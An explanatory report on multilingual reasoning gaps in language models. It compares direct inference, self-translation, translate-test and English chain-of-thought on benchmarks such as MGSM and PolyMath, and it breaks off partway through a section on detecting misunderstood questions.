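# Translate-test and self-translation as evidence about why language models reason worse outside English

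## How questions are translated into English to test a model, and what is compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from English text. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) reports that English made up 78 per cent of the training text of PaLM, a 2022 Google model, and Swahili 0.005 per cent. Such models usually answer reasoning questions less accurately in other languages than in English, and the loss tends to be worst in low-resource languages, such as Swahili or Telugu, which have little text available for training. The difference in accuracy between a model's best language and another is called its cross-lingual reasoning gap. Translating the question into English before the model solves it often closes part of the gap. Researchers disagree about what that gain shows, and much of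 the disagreement is about who translated the question and which two scores the researcher compared.

### One problem, five ways of asking

*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a school mathematics problem in Chinese. In the problem, making a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre cloth (制作一件袍子需要2匹蓝色纤维布料) and half that quantity of white fibre cloth (和这个数量一半的白色纤维布料). The question is how many bolts of cloth it uses altogether (它一共需要用掉多少匹布料), and the answer is 3.

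In direct inference, the model receives the Chinese question, usually with an instruction about how to format the answer, and the researcher scores the response. Liu and colleagues give the instruction in Chinese in one version and in English in another. In a further version, they add the Chinese for "Let's think step by step" to elicit a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. Shi and colleagues use "direct" for an answer with no written working, while Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, use it for any run on the untranslated question. In this report, direct inference means that the question stays in its original language, with or without written working.

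In English chain-of-thought, the question stays in Chinese, but the model is asked to reason step by step in English. The only difference from a direct run with Chinese reasoning is the language of the steps, such as "half of 2 is 1, and 2 + 1 = 3". The model still has to read the question in Chinese.

In self-translation, the model first translates the question into English, then solves the English version without the Chinese in its context. Liu and colleagues request the translation with the added instruction "Don't answer the question, just translate it!" The model might produce "One robe needs 2 bolts of blue cloth and half as much white cloth. How many bolts is that?" (an invented rendering). They then give this text to the same model as a new question, with any translation mistakes left in. Etxaniz and colleagues, who introduced the method, used base models, which continue a text but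 aren't trained to follow instructions, so they put four sample translations before each request. Some prompts fall between self-translation and English chain-of-thought. For example, cross-lingual-thought prompting, which Liu and colleagues also test, asks the model to retell the question in English and solve it in a single reply, with the Chinese still in its context.

In translate-test, a separate system translates the question and the model receives only the English result. Unlike self-translation, this brings in outside knowledge, because a translation system has usually learned from large amounts of parallel text (the same content in two languages) that the model never saw. The English also depends on which system is used. Google Translate's version of the robe problem mentions "2 bolts of blue fiber cloth" but ends with "How many pieces of fabric will it use in total?", so the unit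 changes from bolts to pieces. NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, uses pieces throughout, but its question, "How many pieces of fabric does it take to make?", leaves out the word for "altogether" and the thing being made. A capable model can still reach the answer, 3, from either text.

The English reference version is the dataset's original English text, from which the Chinese was translated. For the robe question it reads "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber", followed by a request for the total; *DRPO* (2025), a paper on making models reason more efficiently, reproduces it. Using the original avoids both the human translation into Chinese and the machine translation back into English. Here the original has only "fiber", but the Chinese spells it out as "fibre cloth", a change translators call explicitation, and Google's English keeps the extra word.

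### From a baseline to a diagnosis

Translate-test was first used for convenience. Agić and Schluter (2017), in *Baselines and test data for cross-lingual inference*, had experts translate 1,332 pairs of English sentences into Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish, then used Google Translate to put them back into English because one of their systems expected English input. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, used the name "translate test" and compared the method with "translate train", which translates the training data into each target language instead. They objected to translate-test on practical grounds, because translating every input takes computing time and the quality of the translation system limits the result. The score doesn't measure how well the classifier understands a language such as Urdu, since the classifier receives only the English translation.

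A model such as GPT-3 takes its task from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, without further training, and can be given the same question in Urdu or in English. Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) tried translate-test with prompted models in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, but they gave the translations to a replica of GPT-3 and compared it with their own multilingual model, XGLM, so the two scores came from different models. Shi and colleagues (2022) ran translated and untranslated questions through the same models, GPT-3 and PaLM, so the difference between a model's two scores could be used to investigate what it lacked on the untranslated questions.

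Translate-test had been a practical aid, but Etxaniz and colleagues used it to investigate why models perform worse outside English. They noted that a gain from translate-test might come from the translator's extra data, so they had the model do the translation itself. They took the gain that remained as evidence that models cannot use their full abilities outside English.

### Where the questions come from

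Most of the tests in this literature were written in English and then translated into other languages. In XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 new English pairs and hired translators to put them into 14 other languages. The translators worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, so that the context of one would not affect the translation of the other. The translated pairs kept the English answer key (the list of answers that the test counts as correct).

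In *XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020), the model picks the more likely cause or result of a situation from two alternatives. One translator worked on each of the 11 languages, choosing the right answers before translating. Translators could replace concepts foreign to the target culture. For instance, the Tamil and Haitian Creole versions have a pipe where the English has a faucet. In XStoryCloze, the model picks the right ending for a four-sentence story. Lin and colleagues made it by having professionals translate an existing English set into ten languages.

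The robe problem comes from MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math). Shi and colleagues paid native speakers to translate the first 250 problems in the test set of GSM8K, an English collection of school math problems, into ten languages. The translators signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation.

Later tests relied more on models for translation. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 problems in 18 languages, from school exercises to olympiad questions. The easiest quarter comes from MGSM. For the rest, GPT-4o drafted translations from English and language experts corrected them. Some of those harder problems come from Chinese entrance examinations and competitions, so their English "original" is presumably a translation too. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) translates 11,829 multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects into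 28 languages besides English. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions, then reviewed and revised its own drafts, with OpenAI models as outside checkers. Professional translators then rated 280 questions in each of 15 languages.

Native questions, unlike translated ones, are written in the test language by a speaker of it. *M3Exam* (Zhang, Aljunied and colleagues, 2023) took its questions from official school examinations. *Kaleidoscope* (2025), a later examination benchmark, puts their number at 12,317, in nine languages. *INCLUDE* (2024) draws 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 examinations in 44 languages to test regional knowledge. *MultiNRC* (2025) uses native questions to test reasoning.

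Translated benchmarks are useful for measuring a gap between languages because every language gets the same questions, so a difference in score should not reflect a difference in difficulty. Native examinations do not guarantee this; *INCLUDE* warns that difficulty may vary between languages and even within one. They also have no English original. However, Conneau and colleagues concede that XNLI, being a translation, does not capture cultural differences between languages.

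### Four scores and what lies between them

Suppose a model answers 250 questions from a benchmark translated into a language other than English. The scores below are made up, with round numbers for easy arithmetic.

| Condition | Source of the English question | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | None; the question stays in its own language | 150 | 60% |
| Self-translation | The model under test | 165 | 66% |
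| Translate-test | A separate translation system | 180 | 72% |
| English reference version | The writer of the original question | 200 | 80% |

At most, the six-point gap between direct inference and self-translation could mean that the model was able to translate 15 more questions and solve the translations, but failed to use those abilities on the untranslated text. But if the model wrote its working in Telugu during the direct run, self-translation changed the language of the working as well as that of the question. An English chain-of-thought run can separate the two changes. A score of 65 on that run would leave only one point to attribute to translating the question. Self-translation also gives the model an extra pass over the text. The prompts may differ in quality too. Where Etxaniz and colleagues had no ready-made prompt in a language, they used Google Translate to make one for direct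 inference, and they acknowledge that such prompts are generally worse than native ones.

The difference of 15 questions is also a net figure. The model might have gained 25 questions and lost 10, in which case translation also did some harm. With those numbers, the standard error of the six-point difference is about 2.3 points, so a good part of that difference could be luck.

Only the translator differs between the scores of 66 and 72. At most, the gain shows that the model could solve another 15 questions in English but couldn't translate them adequately itself, which would point to missing knowledge of the language. But the size of the gain depends on the translation system as well as the model. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, found that replacing a dataset's official translations with NLLB's raised accuracy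 by about three points on XNLI and lowered it by about three on XCOPA. A weak system could erase or reverse the gain. A good one might make the questions easier by stating implicit information or using plainer wording, and the model would then score higher even if it had understood the originals.

Machine translation seems to account for the last eight points. Artetxe and colleagues divide that loss into information lost in translation and a shift in style. A model may do worse on translationese, the features that mark a text as translated, even when the translation preserves the content. On a translated benchmark, though, the English reference version is the original text, so it also lacks any changes the human translators made. If one of them had turned "half that much" into "twice that much", every run that starts from the translated question would inherit the error, while runs on the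 reference version would not. The model may also have seen the public English wording in training, in which case some of its correct answers would be recall.

For the same reason, the three steps do not divide the 20-point gap into three separate causes. A flaw in the translated question can lower the scores for direct inference, self-translation and translate-test together, and it shows up only in the last step. With questions originally written in the language being tested, the eight points in that step would compare one translator with another, since any English version is itself a translation. The order of the scores could also change, and direct inference may score highest if the answer depends on a local idiom that can't be translated into English.

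There are three competing explanations for the gain from translation. The first is that the model fails to process the language the question is asked in. This is an understanding failure, meaning an error that disappears when the model is given the question's meaning in English. The second is that translation removes or spells out cultural content the question depended on, so the English score measures performance on a different task. The third is that the tests were themselves translated from English, so translating a question back largely restores the source text.

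## The view that models have abilities they fail to use in other languages

Suppose a model gets a Telugu question wrong in direct inference, but gets it right after translating the question into English itself. The model produced the English text from the Telugu question and its own weights, the numerical values fixed by training, without help from another system. The weights were therefore enough to get from the Telugu question to the right answer, and the model failed to use that ability in direct inference. Etxaniz and colleagues base their case on this argument. The only outside material in their translation step is the four sample translations in the prompt, which contain nothing about the question.

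If the gain is larger than chance would produce, the argument that the ability exists is hard to fault. The gain is weaker evidence of what went wrong in the direct run, because the two runs can differ in the language the model reasons in, the quality of the prompt and the amount of text the model works through.

### The experiments of 2023

Etxaniz and colleagues published their results in August 2023, using models that are now long out of date. They tested four sizes of XGLM, trained on many languages, and three sizes of LLaMA, trained mostly on English. The five tasks were XStoryCloze, XCOPA, XNLI, MGSM and PAWS-X, in which the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. On MGSM, the models saw eight worked examples and then wrote out their reasoning. On the other four tasks, the researchers put each possible answer into the text and counted the one the model gave the highest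 probability. For comparison, they ran translate-test with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB.

The largest model, LLaMA 30B, had the following accuracy outside English, in per cent.

| Task | Random guessing | Direct inference | Self-translation | Translate-test with NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze | 50 | 56.7 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| XCOPA | 50 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| XNLI | 33 | 37.0 | 43.5 | 46.1 |
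| PAWS-X | 50 | 50.9 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| MGSM | about 0 | 15.5 | 16.3 | 28.6 |
| Average | | 43.1 | 46.6 | 54.2 |

Direct inference was barely better than guessing on several of these tasks, which makes the average gain of 3.5 points more substantial than it looks. On XNLI, direct inference beat guessing by about 4 points, and self-translation beat guessing by about 10. Self-translation raised the average score of the largest XGLM model, with 7.5 billion parameters, from 43.4 to 45.7 (45.9 when recomputed from the five task scores). The researchers repeated the comparison on fifteen other models, including BLOOM and LLaMA 2, and the average rose for all of them, by 0.1 to 4.4 points.

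LLaMA 30B gained only 0.8 points on average on MGSM, but the change varied widely by language. Accuracy rose from 7.2 to 20.8 per cent in Japanese and fell from 33.2 to 9.6 per cent in Spanish. Without Spanish, the average gain would have been 3.5 points. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had gained about five points in Spanish, so the larger model could probably read the language. The larger model's translations of the maths problems also scored slightly worse than the smaller model's on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, although it translated the other four tasks better. Something probably went wrong when it translated MGSM.

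The gain generally grew with model size. For XGLM, it rose from 0.3 points in the smallest model to 0.6, 1.9 and then 2.3 in the largest. For LLaMA, it was 2.8, 2.2 and 3.5 points, and the dip in the middle comes partly from XNLI, where LLaMA 13B was close to guessing even in English. The overall growth is evidence against attributing the whole problem to small models having too little capacity for many languages, because the gain should then shrink as models grow.

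In the biggest models, the gain from self-translation was also larger for high-resource languages. On XStoryCloze, self-translation raised LLaMA 30B's score from 58.6 to 67.0 per cent in Chinese and from 66.7 to 71.4 in Russian. In Telugu the score fell from 53.2 to 49.9, and it also fell in Swahili and Basque. With NLLB's translations, the same model scored about 67 per cent in all three languages. So LLaMA could solve many of the Telugu items in English but could not translate them well enough itself. Self-translation can reveal an unused ability only if the model translates well enough, so the evidence for this view is strongest in high-resource languages, where models need the least help.

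Etxaniz and colleagues also reported that the gap between self-translation and NLLB narrows with scale, and they expected stronger models not to need an outside translator. In their averages, the gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.7 for XGLM, but for LLaMA it was 7.3 points in the smallest model and 7.6 in the largest.

### How much of the gain comes from working in English

Self-translation changes the language of both a maths question and its working. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* had already tested the two changes separately in 2022. The researchers showed GPT-3 and PaLM up to six worked examples and compared working in the question's language, working in English, and having Google translate the question into English first. In the four languages with the least training text (Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili), GPT-3 solved 7.2 per cent of the MGSM problems with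 working in the question's language, 13.9 per cent with English working and 40.7 per cent after Google had translated the question. PaLM's scores were 44.9, 46.8 and 51.2 per cent.

English chain-of-thought adds no outside information, so the "no new information" argument applies to GPT-3's first 6.7 points as well as to self-translation. It doesn't apply to the next 26.8, because Google Translate was far better at Telugu than GPT-3. PaLM had much less to gain from either change. The two models were given similar tasks and prompts but had very different abilities in these languages, so the size of a translation gain reflects the model as much as the language.

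Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two 2023 chat models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Llama-2-70B-Chat, without worked examples. Their appendix lists self-translation scores separately for each language, so the third row below averages them over the language groups used in the main results. The high-resource group is German, Russian, French, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese, and the low-resource group is Swahili, Thai, Bengali and Telugu.

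| MGSM accuracy (%) | ChatGPT, high-resource | ChatGPT, low-resource | Llama-2-70B, high-resource | Llama-2-70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the question's language | 65.1 | 27.1 | 35.5 | 5.6 |
| English chain-of-thought | 70.5 | 47.1 | 45.6 | 7.0 |
| Self-translation | 75.9 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 10.0 |
| Google Translate | 74.7 | 72.7 | 55.5 | 50.0 |

ChatGPT's low-resource column is the best single piece of evidence for unused ability. Its score rose by 45.6 points between the first row and the last. Reasoning in English added 20.0 points, having ChatGPT translate the question added another 14.4, and using Google's translation instead added the last 11.2. ChatGPT therefore made about three-quarters of the total gain without outside help. Each score is based on 1,000 answers, so differences of this size are far too large to be due to chance.

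By contrast, Llama-2-70B got only 4.4 of its 44.4 points without Google's translations. It could do the maths, since it solved half the problems once they were in good English, but it could not translate the Swahili or Telugu into usable English on its own. In the high-resource languages, it recovered 15.5 of 20.0 points by itself. ChatGPT did slightly better in those languages with its own translations than with Google's, as Etxaniz and colleagues had predicted for stronger models.

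Liu and colleagues tested five other benchmarks as well, and over all six, translation by Google gave both models their best average. Single benchmarks did not always follow. On XNLI in low-resource languages, ChatGPT scored 48.6 per cent when both the question and the instructions were in the original language. With only the instructions in English it scored 61.8, which is higher than the 59.1 it reached when Google translated the question and the model reasoned step by step. (On real user queries and native examination questions the results were more mixed still.)

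### Whether extra computation explains it

Self-translation makes a model write and read additional text before it answers, and additional text can help even when it isn't in English. PaLM's average on MGSM rose from 18.6 to 48.1 per cent when it wrote out its working in the question's own language instead of answering at once. Restating a question may have a smaller effect of the same kind. A researcher could test this by having the model paraphrase a Telugu question in Telugu and then solve the paraphrase. If that helped as much as translation, the gain would not be due to English. Neither Etxaniz and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran this control.

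The prompting method in *SoT* (2025) offers a partial substitute. It first has the model think about the question. When the researchers replaced this step with translation, by the model or by an outside system, the results became less robust because translation errors carried over into the later steps. A preliminary step without explicit translation therefore did at least as well, as we would expect if the objection were right. But thinking about a question isn't the same as paraphrasing it in its own language, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extra text from the effect of English.

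Better replies come from data on the amount of computation. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) gave models more computation directly by sampling several answers to each MGSM problem and taking the most common one as final. Artetxe also co-wrote the 2023 study. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, trained further by their developers to follow requests. The averages below are for the version with 7 billion parameters and include English.

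| Answers sampled | Working in the question's language | Self-translation | English chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| 8 | 47.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 |
| 32 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 57.1 |

Eight answers in the question's language beat a single self-translated answer, so extra computation can produce a gain of this size, but it takes eight complete solutions. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *TAPO* that translating an MGSM problem adds about 70 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which was less than 13 per cent of the whole response for the Qwen model they trained. When both methods had 32 answers, self-translation was 6.9 points ahead. It was 3.7 points ahead in the 14-billion-parameter version but slightly behind in the smallest, with 1.5 billion. For the two larger models at least, the amount of computation is not a good explanation for the gain.

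The form of the extra text could still matter. The cross-lingual-thought prompt asks for the English retelling and the solution in a single reply. With it, ChatGPT scored 50.1 per cent on the low-resource MGSM problems, 3.0 points above English chain-of-thought, whereas separate self-translation had gained 14.4 points. If ChatGPT did restate the problems as asked, it produced about as much extra text in both cases but got very different results. A separate request may yield a more careful translation, or leaving the original out of the second step may prevent some confusion. Liu and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct.

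Etxaniz and colleagues have a further reply on the multiple-choice tasks. The model wrote no working there, and when it chose an answer it saw only an English translation in place of the original text. Any benefit from the additional computation therefore had to come through the English wording, which rules out the idea that the model was working out the answer in the extra text. But a plain rewording in Telugu might have helped as much, and only the paraphrase control could show whether it does.

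### Prompts and translated tests

A second objection is that Etxaniz and colleagues used machine-translated prompts in some of their direct runs, whereas self-translation always used English prompts written by people. Prompts can affect scores considerably, as results from another model, PaLM, show. With the working always in English, PaLM solved 46.8 per cent of the MGSM problems in the four least-represented languages when its worked examples were in the language of the question, 46.3 per cent when they were in a mixture of six common languages, and 26.6 per cent when they were in English. The questions and weights were the same each time, so the score with English examples understated the model's ability by about 20 points. A researcher who had used that score as a baseline could have credited translation with a gain that a better prompt would have produced.

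The XNLI results for XGLM show signs of such a problem. In Arabic, all four sizes of the model scored between 33.4 and 33.7 per cent, no better than guessing. In Swahili, which had far less training text, accuracy rose with model size from 36.1 to 45.8 per cent. Scores in Chinese stayed almost as low as in Arabic. It would be strange if the models could read Swahili but not Arabic or Chinese. A template that works badly in those two languages would explain the pattern. After self-translation, the largest model scored 47.0 per cent in Arabic and 48.6 in Chinese. These two languages account for nearly 40 per cent of its total gain on XNLI, and leaving them out lowers the average gain from 4.9 points to 3.5.

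Bad prompts may have inflated the result, but they can't explain all of it. XStoryCloze needs no template, since the prompt is just the story followed by a possible ending. LLaMA still gained 2.2 to 2.9 points on it at every size, though only the largest XGLM gained, by one point. The MGSM prompts came with the dataset, and LLaMA improved on that task too.

All five datasets originated in English, which is a harder problem to deal with. Etxaniz and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the results of methods that use machine translation. They would have preferred questions originally written in each language, but such datasets were scarce, and their experiment does not resolve the problem.

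Liu and colleagues partly answer this question by testing two models optimised for Chinese as well as English. On the Chinese MGSM problems, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat solved 83.2 per cent when it reasoned in Chinese and 81.6 per cent after Google had translated the questions into English. ChatGPT's score rose from 64.4 to 73.2 per cent with translation. If the problems' English origin were enough to make the translated versions easier, Qwen should have gained as well. But Qwen's two scores differ by only four questions out of 250, and a real advantage in Chinese might have cancelled out a benefit from the English wording. Yi-34B-Chat, the other model, still gained six points from translation. At most, this comparison shows that the test's English origin doesn't produce a gain in every model. A firmer answer needs questions originally written in the language being tested.

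### Whether newer models still show the gain

Elhady and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Self-translation hardly changed the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it raised the averages of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models by 2.2 and 2.4 points, similar to the gains of 2023. English chain-of-thought did better than self-translation in all three, scoring 65.2 per cent against 57.6 in the largest. ChatGPT's scores showed the reverse. In the Qwen2.5 models, the unused ability seems to lie mostly in reasoning, and translating the question first brought no further benefit.

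Huang and colleagues found much the same with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored only marginally higher when it translated the questions itself than when it used English chain-of-thought. They then trained one copy of the model to use English chain-of-thought and another to translate first, rewarding both for correct answers to maths problems in several languages. After training, the two copies averaged 75.8 and 76.4 per cent respectively on MGSM. For a Llama model of the same size, the scores were 73.2 and 75.1 per cent. The copies that translated did so in the same response as the solution, so they still had access to the original question. Even so, training removed most of the advantage that an explicit translation might have had.

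Reasoning models, which are trained to write long working before they answer, change the comparison again. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) notes that they often write this working in English whatever the language of the question. Direct inference then already includes English chain-of-thought, so the baseline includes any gain from the language of the working. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that these models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but that translating the question into English sometimes introduces errors the model would probably have avoided by reasoning in the original language.

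Translation by another model still helps reasoning models a great deal in some languages. Kang and Kim tested Qwen3-4B on the easiest problems in PolyMath, and its average score over ten languages rose from 64.4 to 88.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 translated the problems into English. Swahili rose from 32.5 to 84.8 and Zulu from 8.0 to 88.5, while Arabic and Korean gained less than two points each. These gains show that Qwen3-4B can do the maths, but not whether it could have understood the questions by itself, because GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model with its own knowledge of Zulu.

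Another way to look for hidden ability is through training, and the results of Elhady and colleagues may be the strongest recent evidence for the view. They had each model translate 1,000 English maths problems into the other languages, then rewarded it when its answer in one language agreed with its answers across all of them. The training used no answer key, and the only outside text was in English. When the models worked in the question's own language, accuracy rose by an average of 7.8, 15.1 and 21.7 points in the three model sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding agreement only among answers in the same language added 4.6 points, while rewarding agreement with the English answers added 16.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from connecting the other languages to what the model could already do in English.

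There is reason for caution about the size of these figures. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 44.0 per cent of the Russian problems directly and 49.2 per cent with self-translation. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 79.0 per cent of them when it translated first. A model about a fifth of the size is unlikely to be that much better at Russian or arithmetic. The prompts or the method of extracting answers probably lowered the larger model's score, and some of the improvement after training probably came from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

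All of these later studies used small open models, with 14 billion parameters at most in the self-translation runs, so they provide little evidence about the largest current systems. They do suggest where the view no longer holds. When Kang and Kim applied the training method from *TAPO* to Qwen3-4B, using problems in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, its accuracy in Swahili rose from 32.5 to 39.2 per cent. In Yoruba, which was not in the training, it fell from 8.5 to 3.7 per cent, although the model solved 78.4 per cent of the Yoruba problems once GPT-4.1 had translated them into English. The model could reason through most of the problems in English, but the training did not enable it to use that ability when the questions were in Yoruba.

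## The view that reasoning models misread the question before they reason

Reasoning models usually write their reasoning trace (the working before the final response) in English even when the question is in Swahili, so the language of the trace can't be the main reason they still do worse in Swahili than in English. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, attribute most of this gap to a failure to understand the question. They divide the model's output into three stages. The model first works out what the question means, often by translating it into English at the start of the trace. It then reasons, mostly in English, and finally writes a response in the language of the question. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) had already described a related pattern, "quote-and-think", in which a model quotes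 phrases from the question and reasons about them in English.

One of their examples is a Korean problem about a candle that melts by 2 centimetres an hour and burns from one o'clock to five. Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, misread the candle as a matchstick and the hourly rate as a rate per minute. It multiplied 240 minutes by 2 correctly, but because of the misreading it got 480 centimetres instead of 8.

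### Splitting the gap between the stages

To measure how much each stage contributes, Kang and colleagues compared four scores for each language. The base score came from the untranslated question. For the second, they started the model's reasoning trace with a statement that it understood the question as follows, added the English reference version, and let the model continue. Unlike in translate-test, the original question stayed in the prompt. For the third, they took the answer from the reasoning trace instead of the final response, so a correct result still counted if the model garbled it when writing in a language such as Swahili. The fourth combined both changes.

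Qwen3-4B had the following scores on the 125 easiest problems in PolyMath, averaged over three runs.

| Condition | Symbol | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili question only | S₀ | 29.3 |
| English text inserted | Sᵤ | 88.0 |
| Answer taken from the trace | Sₜ | 31.7 |
| Both changes | Sᵤₜ | 90.1 |
| Best language (English), question only | Sₘₐₓ | 96.5 |

The total gap, H, is the distance between the base score and the best language. The researchers then calculate the parts that belong to understanding (U), generating the response (G) and reasoning (R):

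H = Sₘₐₓ − S₀

U = max(0, ½[(Sᵤ − S₀) + (Sᵤₜ − Sₜ)])

G = max(0, ½[(Sₜ − S₀) + (Sᵤₜ − Sᵤ)])

R = H − U − G

U and G are Shapley values, which here average the effect of each change over the two orders in which the changes can be made. Inserting the English text added 58.7 points when it came first and 58.4 when it came second, so U is 58.55. Taking the answer from the trace added 2.4 points when it came first and 2.1 when it came second, so G is 2.25. The total gap is 67.2 points, which leaves 6.4 for reasoning. Understanding, measured by U, accounts for 87 per cent of the gap.

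The order hardly matters in this example, but it can matter in others. For Qwen3-1.7B in Swahili, taking the answer from the trace added only 1.1 points when the model had just the Swahili question, but 11.8 points when it also had the English text. A model that has misread the question rarely has a correct answer in its trace.

The same formulas, applied to the Swahili scores of the other models in the main experiments, give these results.

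| Model | Total gap | Understanding | Generation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.9 | 65.85 | 6.45 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2 | 58.55 | 2.25 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 32.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9 | 18.95 | 0 | 2.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.3 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 6.9 |

Understanding accounts for the largest part of the gap in every row. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap is much smaller, and understanding accounts for only a little over half of it. All of these models are small by current standards, and the results could differ in the largest systems. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested two models in 43 languages and found that accuracy stayed within a fairly narrow range across languages.

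Kang and colleagues had no way to correct a model's reasoning directly, so the reasoning part, R, is a residual. Unless U or G has been cut off at zero, R is Sₘₐₓ − Sᵤₜ, the gap left after both changes. For Qwen3-4B in Swahili, R is eight questions out of 125, and it includes anything the two changes failed to control for. The inserted sentence may also lower scores slightly, because Qwen3-4B's English score fell from 96.5 to 95.2 when the researchers added it there too.

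The German results make "reasoning" a doubtful name for this residual. Qwen3-4B scored 88.0 per cent on the German questions, and the formulas attribute 1.85 points of the 8.5-point gap to understanding and 6.65 to reasoning, slightly more than in Swahili. The model had the same English text in both cases and wrote its working in English, so it's hard to see why it would reason worse about the German versions. Something else is more likely to be lowering the German score.

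The results on harder problems are better evidence that reasoning isn't the weak stage. If it were, the residual should grow as the problems get harder. In Swahili, Qwen3-4B's residual was 5.9 points on the medium PolyMath problems and 3.2 on the hard ones, many of which come from competitions. Understanding accounted for 22.4 of 29.1 points on the medium problems and 21.5 of 25.1 on the hard ones. On science, engineering and mathematics questions from a shorter version of MMLU-ProX, it accounted for 20.6 of 24.2. Kang and colleagues did not test commonsense or cultural questions, where the English text might lose some of the original's meaning.

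### Where English text helps, and who has to supply it

The inserted English text raised Qwen3-4B's average score on the easiest PolyMath problems from 81.1 to 91.9 per cent across all ten languages. More than half of that increase comes from Swahili. Telugu gained 17.8 points and Bengali 11.2, while German and Spanish gained less than two each. Without Swahili, the average gain would have been 5.4 points, so the average depends heavily on which languages the researchers chose.

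The English runs also serve as a control, because their inserted text only repeated the question. This didn't help, so repeating a question is not enough to produce the gain, at least in a language the model already reads well.

Real users' questions don't come with an English reference version, so Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with translations by GPT-4.1. The average was 89.4 per cent, most of the way to the 91.9 per cent reached with the reference version. The gap was wider in Telugu, at 80.5 per cent with GPT-4.1's translations and 87.7 with the reference version. GPT-4.1 may have made mistakes, though the reference version may also repair faults in the test's Telugu wording. When the model was gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1's translations barely changed the average (88.0 before, 87.9 after), although the model's Swahili score rose from 78.7 to 86.4.

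If understanding a question amounts to translating it into English, models should reason best in the languages they translate best. Kang and colleagues had five models translate sentences from FLORES-200, a standard translation test, into English, and GPT-4.1 graded the translations from 0 to 100. The grades had a correlation of 0.951 with each model's accuracy on the easy PolyMath problems, expressed as a fraction of its accuracy in its best language. The three-stage account predicts this, but having more training text in a language would improve both translation and reasoning, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes understanding as a bottleneck even for models that translate well, because they switch back and forth between a prompt in one language and reasoning in English.

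These results seem to conflict with those of Etxaniz and colleagues, whose largest models gained more from self-translation in high-resource languages. Here the low-resource languages gain by far the most. The results differ because those models produced their own English translations, while here the translations come from outside the model. A model can't translate what it doesn't understand, so self-translation does little for a model that barely understands Swahili, while an outside translation supplies the missing meaning. In German the model already understands nearly everything, so an outside translation adds little.

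The baselines also differ, because a model that already reasons in English gets much of the benefit of self-translation without any intervention. Its remaining errors will tend to be those its own translation could not prevent. For example, Kang and Kim's TAPO-trained model still solved hardly any of the Yoruba problems.

### Detecting a misunderstood question

Models often show signs of confusion in their traces, such as translating the same phrase several times. Kang and colleagues therefore tried to detect misunderstandings automatically. To get labeled examples, they counted a question as understood if the model answered it correctly without help, and as misunderstood if it failed without help but succeeded with the English text. They left out questions that the model failed both times.

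The best detector of misunderstanding on the easy PolyMath problems was a small neural network that took Qwen3-4B's internal state at the end of its trace as input. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on understood and misunderstood questions, was 85.5 per cent. Random guessing would score 50, guessing from the model's failure rate in each language scored 66.2, and the model's own judgement of whether it had understood scored 61.6.

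This definition of misunderstanding is very broad because it includes every error that the English text corrects. The model's answers vary from run to run, so some questions will go from wrong to right by luck. The English wording may also resemble a problem from the model's training, or lead it to a better method. When GPT-4.1-mini judged from the question and the trace whether the model had understood, its balanced accuracy against the labels was 71.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 51.9 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, hardly better than chance. Either GPT-4.1-mini is poor at spotting misunderstandings or many of the labelled cases were not misunderstandings.

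A later test by Kang and Kim, who trained the same type of detector for Qwen3-8B, gives similar reason for caution. On the hard PolyMath problems, the detector flagged 63.5 per cent of the English questions for translation into English. These questions needed no translation, so it must have been reacting partly to difficulty.

Kang and Kim also have evidence that doesn't depend on the English text. They took four models' wrong answers to the easy PolyMath problems in ten languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, and asked GPT-5.5 whether each response showed a critical misunderstanding of the question.

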